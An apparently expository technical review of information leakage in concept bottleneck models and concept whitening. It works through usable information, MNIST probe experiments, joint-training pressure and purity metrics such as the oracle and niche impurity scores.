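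A head may instead receive one number per concept, pooled differently from the score the user reads. Suppose the user reads the maximum of a 2 by 2 map and the head receives the average. The top-left value is c1. The other three values also equal c1 if c2 = 1, but are lower by 0.4 if c2 = 0. The maximum is always c1, so the score looks perfectly pure. The average is −0.3, 0, 0.7 or 1, depending on c1 and c2. These four values are all different, so the average determines both concepts.

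*Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that position information survives when a network averages each channel over the whole image, because the network encodes position in the pattern of averages across channels. A head that receives only these averages can therefore still use the layout of the image. But in this case a user could, in principle, inspect the information by reading the averages of all the channels.

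Heads with convolutional or dense layers that take the whole map as input have the widest access to its contents. A dense layer gives each value in the map its own weight, so it can subtract one column from another directly. A convolutional layer compares neighbouring locations, and a stack of several can compare locations across the whole map. Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 has a head of this kind. When the whitening layer is at position 16, only a few layers follow it, but at position 2 the head is nearly the entire network.

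### What a head can extract depends on its capacity

Mutual information counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could work out, but a real head may be unable to use much of it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages. An intercepted message has high mutual information with an opponent's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it.

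They therefore define information relative to a set V of models that the observer is able to use, which they call a predictive family. Applied to a map A and a concept Cⱼ, the definition is:

I_V(A → Cⱼ) = H_V(Cⱼ) − H_V(Cⱼ | A)

H_V(Cⱼ | A) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach when predicting Cⱼ from A, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. H_V(Cⱼ) is the lowest average loss without any input, when the model can only use how common the concept is. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Adding models to V cannot raise the lowest loss, so a larger family has at least as much usable information, as long as every family can express how common the concept is.

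The two small examples show how much the family matters. Here "linear" means a weighted sum followed by a sigmoid, and the values are for information about c2:

| What the head receives | Type of head | Usable information about c2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of channel A | Any | 0 bits |
| All four values of channel A | Linear | 1 bit |
| Average of the second map | Linear | About 0.06 bits |
| Average of the second map | Network with a hidden layer | 1 bit |

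The last two rows differ because of the order of the averages. From smallest to largest, the averages −0.3, 0, 0.7 and 1 correspond to c2 = 0, 1, 0 and 1. A linear head's prediction can only rise or only fall as the average increases, so it does little better than guessing. A hidden layer lets the prediction rise, fall and rise again. But with channel A, even a linear head can recover c2 perfectly if it receives the whole map. Using a simple head therefore does not guarantee against leakage when its input is large.

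Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality. Decrypting a message makes it more useful to a reader, even though the decrypted text contains no new information in the ordinary sense. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Pooling can have the same effect. If an airplane can appear anywhere in the picture, a linear head may detect it more easily from the map's maximum than from the 49 separate values, because a linear head cannot compute a maximum. So although the map always contains at least as much information as the score, a weak head may extract more from the score.

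The gap between map and score has a usable version too. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes usable conditional information, which is the information that a representation provides beyond another variable. For a concept map, it is the reduction in loss when a model that already receives the score also receives the map:

I_V(A → Cⱼ | S(A)) = H_V(Cⱼ | S(A)) − H_V(Cⱼ | S(A), A)

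This quantity is easier to estimate than the gap in mutual information, which is hard to measure for data with many dimensions. A researcher can train one predictor on the score alone and another on the score and the map, then compare their losses on new images. Xu and colleagues prove that for families of predictors with limited complexity, estimates of usable information become reliable as the number of examples grows.

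However, the result applies only to the family of models the researcher chose. A probe with more capacity than the head can find information the head cannot use, and a weaker probe can miss information the head uses.

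## The MNIST experiment that recovered every concept from every dimension

In 2021, Mahinpei and colleagues trained a probe on the activation maps of a small whitened network and recovered each of three concepts from each of its eight channels. They base their objection to the three purity checks on this experiment, which they call Demonstration 4. It takes up about a page in the appendix of a paper they presented as a workshop poster at ICML, a machine learning conference. The result is good evidence that the maps leak, but much weaker evidence about the network's predictions, because the head could use very little of what the probe found.

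### The network and its task

MNIST is a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Mahinpei and colleagues kept only the digits 1 to 6 and trained a network to decide whether a digit is less than 4, so about half of the images are positive. They defined three concepts, "is 1", "is 2" and "is 3". These form a complete concept set, since a digit in this range is less than 4 exactly when one of the three concepts is true.

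The paper gives the label rule as c₁ + c₂ + c₃ > 1, which must be a mistake for c₁ + c₂ + c₃ ≥ 1. No digit is both a 1 and a 2, so the sum never exceeds 1, and the printed rule would label every image "no". The formula may be left over from the paper's previous demonstration, which uses the same one but allows several concepts to be true at once.

The ordinary version of the network has five convolutional layers with 8, 16, 32, 16 and 8 filters, each followed by batch normalisation. Max pooling follows the second, fourth and fifth layers and keeps the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. Global average pooling then reduces each of the last eight maps to its average, and a linear layer with a single output combines the eight averages into a prediction.

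For the whitened version, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the last batch normalisation layer with concept whitening, using Chen and colleagues' published code. They aligned the first channel with "is 1" and the second with "is 2". They used no examples of "is 3" for alignment, and left the other six channels unassigned to see whether the missing concept would end up there.

The paper does not state whether the convolutions pad the edges of the image with zeros. Each channel's map at the whitening layer would be 7 by 7 with padding but only 2 by 2 without it. The larger size seems more likely because the probe applies two more convolutions to the map.

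### One trial that passed the checks

Correlations between the channels fell early in training, but high AUCs were harder to get. In most trials, one aligned channel reached an AUC above 0.8 for its concept while the other did not improve. Mahinpei and colleagues report a trial in which both exceeded 0.9, the channels were less correlated than in the ordinary network, and images of different concepts were less similar.

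Picking a successful trial is reasonable, since one network that passes the checks and still leaks is enough to show that the checks are insufficient. But one trial doesn't show how often such networks occur, and the paper does not give the number of trials.

The task may partly explain the failed trials. Alignment only rotates the features that the network has learned from the task, and this task encourages the last layer to represent 1, 2 and 3 alike. With eight channels, there may be no direction that separates 2s from 1s and 3s. Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 had 512 channels and was trained on scene recognition, which benefits from telling many kinds of object apart.

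The overlap between task and concepts also makes an AUC of 0.9 less impressive than it sounds. Here are four imaginary channels, each reduced to one number per image. The AUCs compare images of the named digit with images of the other five, assuming that all six digits are equally common:

| Digits the channel responds to | AUC for "is 1" | AUC for "is 2" | Task accuracy from this channel alone |
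|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.0 | 0.4 | 67% |
| 1 and 2 equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 83% |
| 1, 2 and 3 equally | 0.8 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 1 strongly, 2 and 3 weakly | 1.0 | 0.7 | 100% |

A channel that cannot distinguish a 1 from a 2 still has an AUC of 0.9 for both concepts. A channel that contains only the answer to the task has an AUC of 0.8, the level that one concept exceeded in most trials. The channel in the last row has a perfect AUC for "is 1", even though the whole task can also be solved from its single number alone.

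In the main text, Mahinpei and colleagues write that each single number predicts only one concept. But the AUCs above 0.9 that they report in the appendix cover only each channel's own concept, so they do not establish that even the single numbers were pure in the reported trial.

### How much the probe recovered

The probe was a small network with two convolutional layers, of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a linear layer. It received the full map of one whitened channel and learned to predict each of the three concepts. It predicted every concept from every channel with above 95% accuracy, including from the six channels that had no assigned concept.

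The paper does not give a baseline for the 95% accuracy. Each concept is true for about one image in six, so a probe that always predicts "no" would be right about 83% of the time. The reported 95% is far above this. Out of every 100 images, about 17 are positive and the probe gets 5 wrong. Even if all 5 errors were missed positives, the probe would find at least 70% of the positives, compared with none for a probe that always predicts "no".

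A second baseline is how well the true label of one concept predicts another. The concepts are mutually exclusive, so a digit that is a 1 cannot be a 2. Predicting "is 2" from the absence of "is 1" gives an AUC of 0.6, because the 1 correctly ranks below the 2 and the other four digits tie with it. Under the definition of purity in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, an AUC of 0.6 would therefore not indicate impurity on this dataset. The baseline for accuracy stays at 83%, because a digit that is not a 1 is still probably not a 2.

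Mutual information puts the probe and the true label on the same scale. A concept that is true for one image in six has an uncertainty of 0.65 bits. Fano's inequality converts a probe's error rate into an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty, which is 0.29 bits for 5% errors. If the accuracy holds on new images, each map therefore contains at least 0.36 bits about each concept, while the true label "is 1" contains only 0.05 bits about "is 2".

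This is inter-concept leakage by a wide margin. The term applies to four of the 24 combinations of channel and concept: "is 2" and "is 3" from the first channel, and "is 1" and "is 3" from the second. In two other combinations, the channel predicts its own concept, as it should. The remaining 18 involve unassigned channels, which have no concept against which to judge their purity.

The probe's success has a fairly mundane explanation. A 7 by 7 map of a handwritten digit is a small, filtered picture of it. If the filter responds to strokes, the digit's shape may remain visible in the map whatever concept the channel is aligned with, and a small convolutional network is good at recognising such shapes.

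Whitening and alignment did not remove the leakage. We cannot tell whether whitening reduced it, increased it or made no difference, because the experiment had no control with the same probe trained on single channels of the ordinary network.

### What this head could use

Mahinpei and colleagues' objection to the purity checks assumes that the head can use the whole map. The head of Chen and colleagues' ResNet18 can, but in the MNIST network no convolution follows the whitening layer. If Aⱼ is the map of channel j, the head computes:

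pⱼ = average, over all 2 by 2 blocks, of the largest value of Aⱼ in the block

z = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₈p₈

The output z determines whether the network answers "less than 4". The linear layer receives just eight numbers per image, one for each channel. The value pⱼ is almost the same as Chen and colleagues' max-pool mean, so this head receives nearly the same pooled number the user reads for each channel.

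Pooling discards most of the layout that the probe could use. Swapping the four values in the top-left block of a 2's whitened map with the four in its bottom-right block would scramble the picture of the digit, and a probe trained on intact maps might no longer classify it correctly. The network's output would stay the same, because the average of the block maxima does not depend on where the blocks are.

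The layout can still affect pⱼ, but only through a single number. For example, two strong responses raise the average more when they are in different blocks than when they are in the same one.

This is an inference from the layers listed in the paper, which omits two relevant details. One is the activation function, which in networks of this kind often sets negative values to zero after normalisation. If it does so here, pⱼ differs slightly from the max-pool mean, and the number the head receives could contain information that the score does not. For example, a map with block maxima of 2 and −2 has the same max-pool mean as a map with block maxima of 0 and 0, but the head would receive 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

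Mahinpei and colleagues also omit the scoring rule behind the reported AUCs. If they used the plain mean or the maximum, the user's number and the head's number would differ more. In either case, the linear layer would receive no more than one number per channel.

Mahinpei and colleagues write that feature importance may be meaningless unless the rest of the model has access only to the values used to compute the AUC. Their network nearly meets this condition. The probe therefore shows that each map contained information about all three digits, but it does not show that this head used that information.

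Research on other networks has found the same gap between what a probe can decode and what a network uses. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some training sets, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was almost the same for models trained on both tenses.

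Much of this information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the models received as input. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy for tense fell to between 60% and 63%. The shape of a digit may similarly end up in a whitened map because it is in the image and the earlier layers have not removed it.

Huang and Chang (2025) offer a closer comparison in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, to count between one and ten black shapes. In its final layers, a linear probe could predict the count with more than 90% accuracy from a single patch containing a shape. Yet when they replaced that patch's activations with those from an image with a different count, the network's answer did not change.

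In the middle layers, by contrast, the probe did poorly, but replacing the activations could change the answer. Probes can therefore understate a representation's role as well as overstate it.

Later layers of a transformer could, in principle, have read those patches, so Huang and Chang had to run an experiment. For the MNIST network, the list of layers is enough to rule out the head using any spatial pattern that leaves pⱼ unchanged.

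### The two weights

Mahinpei and colleagues also examined the weights of the final linear layer. The first channel's weight was 0.874 and the second's was 0.056, almost 16 times smaller. Since "is 1" and "is 2" matter equally to the label, someone who used the weights to measure importance would wrongly conclude that "is 1" matters far more.

This is a fair warning against reading the weights that way, but hidden spatial information cannot by itself explain the difference. The weights multiply the pooled numbers p₁ and p₂, and training adjusts them using only those numbers, so a pattern that pooling removes cannot affect either weight. Several other explanations fit the described network.

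One possibility is that an unassigned channel made the second channel redundant. Suppose p₁ and p₂ are the true labels for "is 1" and "is 2", with no leakage, and a third channel responds equally to 2s and 3s. A head with weights of 1, 0 and 1 on these channels then solves the task perfectly. The second weight is zero even though its channel is pure and its concept is as important as the first.

scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, part of the documentation of a widely used machine learning library, explains the general principle. A coefficient describes how an input relates to the target when all the other inputs stay constant. If another channel already identifies the 2s, the second channel has little left to add.

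Whitening can leave such redundancy in place because it removes correlations between values at the same location, not between pooled numbers. For example, one channel might detect the flat base of a 2, and another the curved top that 2s and 3s share. Because the two channels respond at different places in the image, their values can be uncorrelated at each location even though their pooled numbers rise together whenever the image shows a 2.

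Conversely, a channel can get a large weight without containing any information about the task. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, where s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The model recovers the signal by computing x₁ − x₂, so the weights are 1 and −1, even though x₂ contains no signal. In the MNIST network, d might be the thickness of the pen stroke, and part of the large weight on the first channel could serve to cancel such a disturbance in other channels.

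*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes a different measure, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014. It replaces each input's weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. If s and d are independent, the measure gives the disturbance x₂ an importance of zero. In the example with the redundant channel, it gives the first two channels the same value, 1/12, although their weights are 1 and 0. Applied to the MNIST network, it might have made "is 1" and "is 2" look much more alike.

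Differences in scale are another possible cause. Whitening gives every channel a variance of 1 across all locations and images, but it does not equalise the variance of the pooled numbers. If p₂ varied more from image to image than p₁, a smaller weight could have the same effect on the output. But to explain the whole difference, p₂ would have to vary almost 16 times as much as p₁. That seems a lot for two channels with equal variance before pooling, so scale probably explains at most part of the difference.

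The pooled numbers, which the user can see, may also contain real leakage. The channel in the last row of the table of imaginary channels responds strongly to 1s and weakly to 2s and 3s. A head can solve the task with that channel alone and give the second channel a weight near zero. This explanation seems plausible because the task pushes the network to treat the three digits alike, and because the reported AUCs do not rule it out.

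In that case, the weights would correctly reflect that the network relies on the first channel and ignores the second. But the first channel also responds to 2s and 3s, so it would be a mistake to treat its weight as the importance of "is 1". With a redundant channel, the first two channels match their names, and the mistake is to treat a small weight as evidence that a concept is irrelevant.

The published details don't show which explanation is right. The paper reports only two of the eight weights, from one trained network, so we don't know whether an unassigned channel had a large weight or whether another training run would have favoured "is 2". Training the probe on p₁ alone would have tested whether the pooled number leaks. Shuffling p₂ between images, as Chen and colleagues do for their importance score, would have measured how much the head relied on the second channel.

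## Leakage when the head sees only one number per concept

A head that receives one number per concept cannot use the patterns inside an activation map. But that number can still leak information, even if the encoder was trained without the task. Mahinpei and colleagues showed this with several small experiments in the same paper as their concept whitening test.

### Scores as distances

Most concept encoders end with a weighted sum. If h is the output of the last hidden layer, the logit for a concept is w · h + b, and the sigmoid turns it into a score between 0 and 1. On the decision surface, the logit is 0 and the score is 0.5. The logit equals the signed distance of h from that surface multiplied by the length of w. The score therefore gives the distance as well as the side h is on, whereas the true label gives only a side.

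Lockhart and colleagues illustrate this with points scattered around four centres in a plane. The concept separates the upper half from the lower half. Here are the scores if the encoder uses a point's height as its logit:

| Centre | Concept label | Task label | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

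The concept label doesn't help predict the task label, because each of its values occurs equally often with both task labels. But the four scores are all different, so a flexible head can recover the task label from them. In Lockhart and colleagues' trained networks, the head classified 85.6% of the points correctly when it received the soft scores and 49.5% when the scores were rounded to 0 or 1.

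Each additional concept gives the head another distance. If h contains two values, the head can calculate both from the logits of two concepts with different directions. In general, a head can recover all of h once there are as many concepts with independent directions as there are values in h.

A perfect encoder that was always certain would output only 0 and 1, and the distances would disappear. Real encoders are less certain, sometimes for good reason. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept is impossible to determine for points with one task label and easy to determine for the rest, so a score near 0.5 reveals the task label. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded ones. This is leakage by definition, because the true concept label doesn't contain that information. Lockhart and colleagues still consider this kind of uncertainty worth keeping.

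### Parity from two missing digits

In their best-known example, Mahinpei and colleagues trained models to predict whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They used equal numbers of odd and even MNIST digits, chose the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. The true concept labels are then 0 for every image, so a head that receives them can only guess. But when they trained a sequential model, its head classified 69% of the test images correctly from the two predicted concept probabilities.

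The two scores had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the images' first principal component, the direction in which the pixel values vary most. That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy.

The absence of 4s and 5s makes the result striking but the test unusual. Training without any 4s does not teach the encoder what a 4 looks like. The concept loss only pushes its output towards 0 for every image, and the head uses whatever variation remains.

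When Lockhart and colleagues left out 3s and 4s in their version of the test, parity accuracy was 67.3% with soft scores and 50.5% with rounded ones. When they put those digits back, the figures were 64.2% and 59.6%. Two perfect hard concepts should give about 60%, because they determine the parity of one digit in five and leave the head at chance on the rest. If the soft model also got nearly all the 3s and 4s right, its accuracy on the other eight digits was only about 55%. So leakage persists when the encoder has real examples to learn from, but in this case it is much weaker.

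### When the bottleneck is as wide as the input

Mahinpei and colleagues' first numbered demonstration uses points with two features. Each point has one of three mutually exclusive concepts, and the task boundary cuts across all three. About 60% of the points have a positive task label.

| What the head receives | Task accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Predicted concepts, sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
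| Predicted concepts, linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

The encoder with linear outputs identified the correct concept only 87.0% of the time, yet its predictions were far more useful for the task than the true concept labels. Because the concepts are mutually exclusive, its three outputs contain two independent numbers. The input also has two features, so the encoder could keep nearly all the information in it, and plots of the outputs look like a slightly distorted copy of the original data. Leakage is easier here than with bird photographs, which have far more dimensions than a list of bird attributes.

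The drop from 95.9% to 89.5% came from changing the output function. A sigmoid keeps all the information in a logit, but it squeezes extreme values together and makes the task boundary harder to learn. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that task accuracy depends on such design choices as well as on the concepts.

### Random concepts

The second demonstration uses concepts with no meaning at all. Mahinpei and colleagues took 500 images each of 0, 1, 6 and 7 for training and the same number for testing. To create a concept, they gave every pixel a random weight between 0 and 1, and labelled an image "true" if its weighted sum fell below a random threshold. They then compared how well hard and soft versions of these concepts predict parity, averaged over ten runs:

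| Number of random concepts | Hard | Soft | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% | 14.1 |

A similar network that received all 784 pixels reached 99% accuracy. With 100 soft concepts, the head therefore achieves most of that accuracy using numbers that mean nothing to a person.

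The hard concepts also do surprisingly well, probably in part because none of the weights is negative. Every weighted sum therefore largely measures how much ink the image contains. A 0 or a 6 usually takes more ink than a 1 or a 7, so in this dataset the amount of ink is a clue to parity.

More generally, a hard concept contains at most one bit, but many together can locate an input quite precisely. Ten different thresholds on the amount of ink divide the images into 11 ranges, and the ten yes/no answers identify which range an image is in. Thresholds in different directions can separate the images more finely, since ten straight lines can cut a plane into 56 regions.

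If the hard concepts in this experiment are the true labels, as they appear to be, they don't leak in the strict sense, because they contain nothing beyond themselves. In that case, the experiment shows instead that a large set of meaningless labels can support an accurate head. *Predicted* hard concepts can leak through their errors. If an encoder wrongly predicts black wings for every bird of one brown species, the prediction carries information about the species that the true label does not. Parisini and colleagues treat hard models as free of leakage by construction, because the head is trained on true labels and so can't learn to use such errors.

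### Why joint training adds pressure

In the experiments so far, leakage is a by-product of training on the concepts. Joint training directly rewards leakage, because small changes to a concept score can improve task performance a lot while raising the concept loss very little.

Suppose the "black wings" score for a crow drops from 0.99 to 0.95 as part of a code for the species. The concept loss is the negative logarithm of the score, so it rises by about 0.04. Margeloiu and colleagues weighted the concept loss by λ = 0.01 for the bird photographs, which makes the rise in total loss only 0.0004. If the change lets the head distinguish two species it had rated equally likely, the task loss falls by up to 0.69, more than a thousand times as much. Even at λ = 1, the task loss can still fall by more than the concept loss rises. The score stays well above 0.5, so the concept's measured accuracy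 doesn't change.

Mahinpei and colleagues' third demonstration shows how far this can go. They drew three independent coordinates x, y and z from a normal distribution centred on 0, and computed seven input features from them. The concepts x₊, y₊ and z₊ are true when the corresponding coordinate is positive, and the task is to decide whether at least two are true. They trained three joint models, here with λ = 0.1, and measured how well each bottleneck number ranks examples by each concept:

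| Model | Own concept (AUC) | z₊ from the x₊ and y₊ numbers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| All three concepts | Above 0.999 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| x₊ and y₊ only | 0.97 and 0.98 | 0.75 and 0.74 |
| x₊ and y₊, plus an unassigned number | Above 0.999 | 0.68 and 0.69 |

Pure numbers would give about 0.5 in the last column because the concepts are independent. Even the complete concept set does not achieve this, although three pure numbers would have been enough for the head to solve the task.

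The model without z₊ gives the clearest evidence of leakage. The true labels of x₊ and y₊ can give at most 75% accuracy, because they disagree half of the time and the answer then depends on z₊. The paper puts this limit at about 83%, but that is a mistake, since its own head trained on the true labels got 75%. The corresponding task AUC is 0.875, but the joint model reached 0.999. Its two numbers must have carried almost all the information about z₊ while still predicting x₊ and y₊ well.

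This simple code would do it:

first number = x₊ + 0.3 z₊

second number = y₊ + 0.3 z₊

The head adds the two numbers and answers yes if the total is above 1.3. For example, if x₊ and z₊ are true, the total is 1.6, and if only x₊ is true, it is 1. This solves the task without error, and each number is still always higher when its own concept is true than when it is false.

The AUC for z₊ in this code is exactly 0.75. The first number can be 0, 0.3, 1 or 1.3, and an example with z₊ alone always ranks below one with x₊ alone. No number that ranks x₊ perfectly can have a higher AUC for an independent concept. So the measured values of about 0.75 are close to the maximum, although they look like moderate impurity. A probe with a hidden layer could recover z₊ perfectly from the first number, since the four values are all different.

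The extra, unassigned number was meant to encode z₊ separately. Its AUC for z₊ was 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it doesn't consistently align with the missing concept. But training doesn't determine the sign of an unassigned number, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The wide spread suggests that the number encoded z₊ in some runs and encoded it with the sign reversed in others. Even with this number added, the other two weren't pure, and the head's weights still exaggerated the importance of x₊.

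Parisini and colleagues identify missing concepts as one of several causes of leakage in models with one number per concept. They compared complete and incomplete concept sets for 15 combinations of dataset and concept-loss weight, and found more leakage with the incomplete set in 14. A head that is too simple has a similar effect. When the task was a nonlinear function of the concepts and the head was linear, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons, because the encoder distorted the concept scores to make up for the nonlinearity the head could not represent. Leakage was also harder to reduce when the scores were logits than when they were probabilities.

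Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it. When λ exceeded about 10, the model often failed to learn the task properly or leakage rose again. Leakage in a standard CBM can be small, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a paper on synthetic benchmarks for CBMs, reports one training run with scores of 0.052 for task leakage and 0.012 for inter-concept leakage, where 0 means no leakage.

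Preventing the head from exploiting leakage lowers accuracy when concepts are missing. As Espinosa Zarlenga removed concepts from the bird dataset, independently trained models lost more accuracy than models that allow task leakage.

### Separately trained models find similar codes

On the bird photographs, two joint models that start from the same pretrained image network encode the extra information in similar ways, even though they train separately. The head of one works well on the concept scores of the other. With concept labels for individual photographs, joint models identify about 70% of the birds and sequential models about 40%. Combining one joint model's encoder with another's head still gives far better results than a sequential model, so most of the extra information must be in a form that both joint models share.

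The similarity weakens when the two models use very different concept-loss weights. It largely disappears when the networks start from random weights, although those networks are also much less accurate. The codes aren't identical, since a small classifier can identify with 82% to 98% accuracy which of two joint models produced a set of scores.

Compared with sequential training, joint training tends to change scores most for concepts that are almost always absent or almost always present. These concepts give the head little information in a sequential model, so their scores have room for other information. The strength of this relationship varies considerably from model to model.

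A sequential head also does better with a joint encoder's scores than with its own encoder's, even though it never trained on the joint encoder's scores. Some of the extra information is therefore in a form that an ordinary head can already use. Freezing a head trained on ordinary concept scores may not stop a retrained encoder from passing it extra information.

### Label-free models and meaningless concepts

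Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) ran a test closely related to Mahinpei and colleagues' random concepts on label-free CBMs, which take concept names from a language model and imitate CLIP's similarity scores. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, they replaced the concept names with random strings of letters or with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on ImageNet100, which has 100 kinds of object.

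In many label-free models, the concept scores are a linear function of the image features, W₁h, and the head is also linear, so the output is W₂W₁h, or Wh with W = W₂W₁. If there are enough concepts, W can be any matrix, and the model can do whatever an ordinary linear classifier can do with the same features. Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings as concepts, while the ResNet50 that supplied the features normally produces only 2,048 of them, so the concept layer was not a bottleneck. A small concept set would restrict W. This fits an earlier finding, cited in *VLG-CBM* (2024), that random concept sets approach the accuracy of carefully chosen ones as the number of concepts grows.

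Tapli and colleagues propose adding a nonlinear layer to the encoder so that the two matrices no longer merge. Accuracy with meaningless concepts then fell from roughly 85% to 60%. They write that this forces predictions to pass through the concepts. The choice of concepts does matter with the added layer, but information still leaks, since 60% is far above the 1% expected from guessing.

### Shuffled concepts and true concepts

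Seokhun Park ran two leakage tests in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in November 2026. The paper's model learns typical combinations of concepts, so correcting one concept also updates related ones. Its head receives hard concepts. Park compared it with an ordinary hard CBM, a label-free CBM, and a stochastic CBM, which models correlations between concepts with a normal distribution.

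The first test shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. The labels keep their frequencies and their correlations with each other, but no longer have anything to do with the image they belong to. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, chance is 1%:

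| Model | Accuracy with shuffled concepts |
|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 1.0% |
| Hard CBM | 1.0% |
| Stochastic CBM | 5.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 65.3% |

The label-free model was about as accurate as it was with correctly matched concepts (64.8%). Park attributes this to its head reading category information from the continuous concept values. The way the model prepares these values probably helps. An encoder trained on shuffled targets should output nearly the same value for every image, with slight variations that depend on the image features. The model then standardises each concept, which enlarges those variations to a normal size. With 892 concepts, the head receives 892 different mixtures of the image features, much like the scores for random strings.

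Park had to switch off a filter that removes concepts the encoder predicts poorly, because it would have removed every concept. The test therefore shows what information the continuous values can carry, but an actual label-free model would have rejected these concepts. Park also didn't test the ordinary soft CBM, which is the most common design, so we don't know where it would fall between 1% and 65%.

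The second test keeps the correct training labels and gives the head the true concepts at test time. If the head uses the concepts as intended, accuracy should rise or at least stay the same. It rose for the latent class, hard and stochastic models, and fell sharply for the label-free one. A related experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories and 143 concepts, shows the change as a user reveals true concepts in random order:

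| Model | None revealed | 10 revealed | 50 revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class CBM | 87.7% | 88.5% | 89.9% |
| Hard CBM | 86.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 86.7% | 85.1% | 77.8% |

Revealing a concept to the label-free model replaces its value with the average for training images that have the same label. This erases all variation among those images, including any information it carried about the category. Part of the drop may instead occur because the head never trained on such averages and may handle them badly even where no useful information is lost. The shuffling test avoids this problem by retraining the head on the values it will receive.

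## Measuring how much a concept dimension carries

Shuffling labels and revealing true concepts test a whole model. To find out which concepts leak, and how much, researchers examine each representation separately by training probes on it or estimating mutual information. Most of their measures subtract the information already available from the true concept labels.

For "is 1" and "is 2" in the MNIST experiment, this correction was about 0.05 bits. With six equally common digits, "is 2" has an uncertainty of 0.650 bits. Knowing the true label of "is 1" removes all of this uncertainty when the image is a 1, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, a 2 has a probability of 1/5 and the uncertainty is 0.722 bits. The average is 5/6 × 0.722 = 0.602 bits, so the two labels share 0.650 − 0.602 = 0.048 bits. An "is 1" dimension leaks "is 2" only if it contains more than 0.048 bits of information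 about "is 2".

### Probes: the purity matrix and two impurity scores

*Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* makes this correction with AUCs. It arranges them in a purity matrix with one row and one column per concept:

π(Ĉ, C)ᵢⱼ = AUC of a probe that predicts Cⱼ from Ĉᵢ

Each probe is a small network with one hidden layer of 32 units. It learns from 80% of the model's test data, and the other 20% provide the AUC. A probe can take a number, a vector or a whole map as input. A second matrix, π(C, C), uses the true labels as inputs and shows how well they predict each other. The oracle impurity score (OIS) is the distance between the two matrices:

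OIS = (2/k) × √( Σᵢⱼ (π(Ĉ, C)ᵢⱼ − π(C, C)ᵢⱼ)² )

The factor 2/k keeps the score between 0 and 1, because two AUCs can differ by at most 0.5. In the earlier worked example, channel A represented c1 but also encoded c2 as a difference between its left and right columns. A probe on the full map predicts c2 with an AUC of 1, whereas a probe on the true label of c1 gets 0.5. The two AUC matrices differ only in this entry, so the OIS is 2/2 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the probe receives the max-pool mean instead of the full map, the matrices are identical and the OIS is 0.

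Correlated concepts lower the highest OIS that leakage can produce. For three of the six digits, each true label predicts each of the other two with an AUC of 0.6. Even if every dimension predicted all three labels perfectly, the OIS would be only 0.65.

The OIS also rises when a representation predicts its *own* concept badly. With five independent concepts, an encoder that outputs pure noise gets 0.45. A high score can therefore indicate poor learning as well as leakage. The number of probes grows with the square of the number of concepts, so the 112 bird attributes require 12,544 probes.

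Information about a concept can also be spread over several representations, none of which reveals much alone. The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for this in four steps:

1. Correlate every representation with the true label of concept j. For a map, use the value with the strongest correlation.
2. Choose a threshold and put every representation above it into the "niche" of concept j.
3. Hide the niche from a classifier that predicts concepts from the whole bottleneck, and measure its AUC for concept j from the rest.
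4. Average this AUC over all concepts and over thresholds from 0 to 1.

An NIS of 0.5 is meant to indicate that the representations outside the niche contain no information about the concept. The score can be higher even when every dimension is pure, because it does not correct for true labels that predict each other and because, at high thresholds, the concept's own representation can fall outside the niche.

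### A code hidden in sixteen intervals

To test the two scores, the researchers built a representation that leaks by design. They generated five mildly correlated yes/no concepts and represented each by one number. In the pure version, this number is a random value between 0.95 and 1 if the concept is true, and between 0 and 0.05 if it is false. In the impure version, they split both ranges into 16 equal intervals, one for each combination of the other four concepts. For example, a value between 0.984 and 0.988 means that the concept is true and that the others are true, false, true and true. Each number then reveals all five concepts, but rounding it to 0 or 1 still gives the correct value of its own concept.

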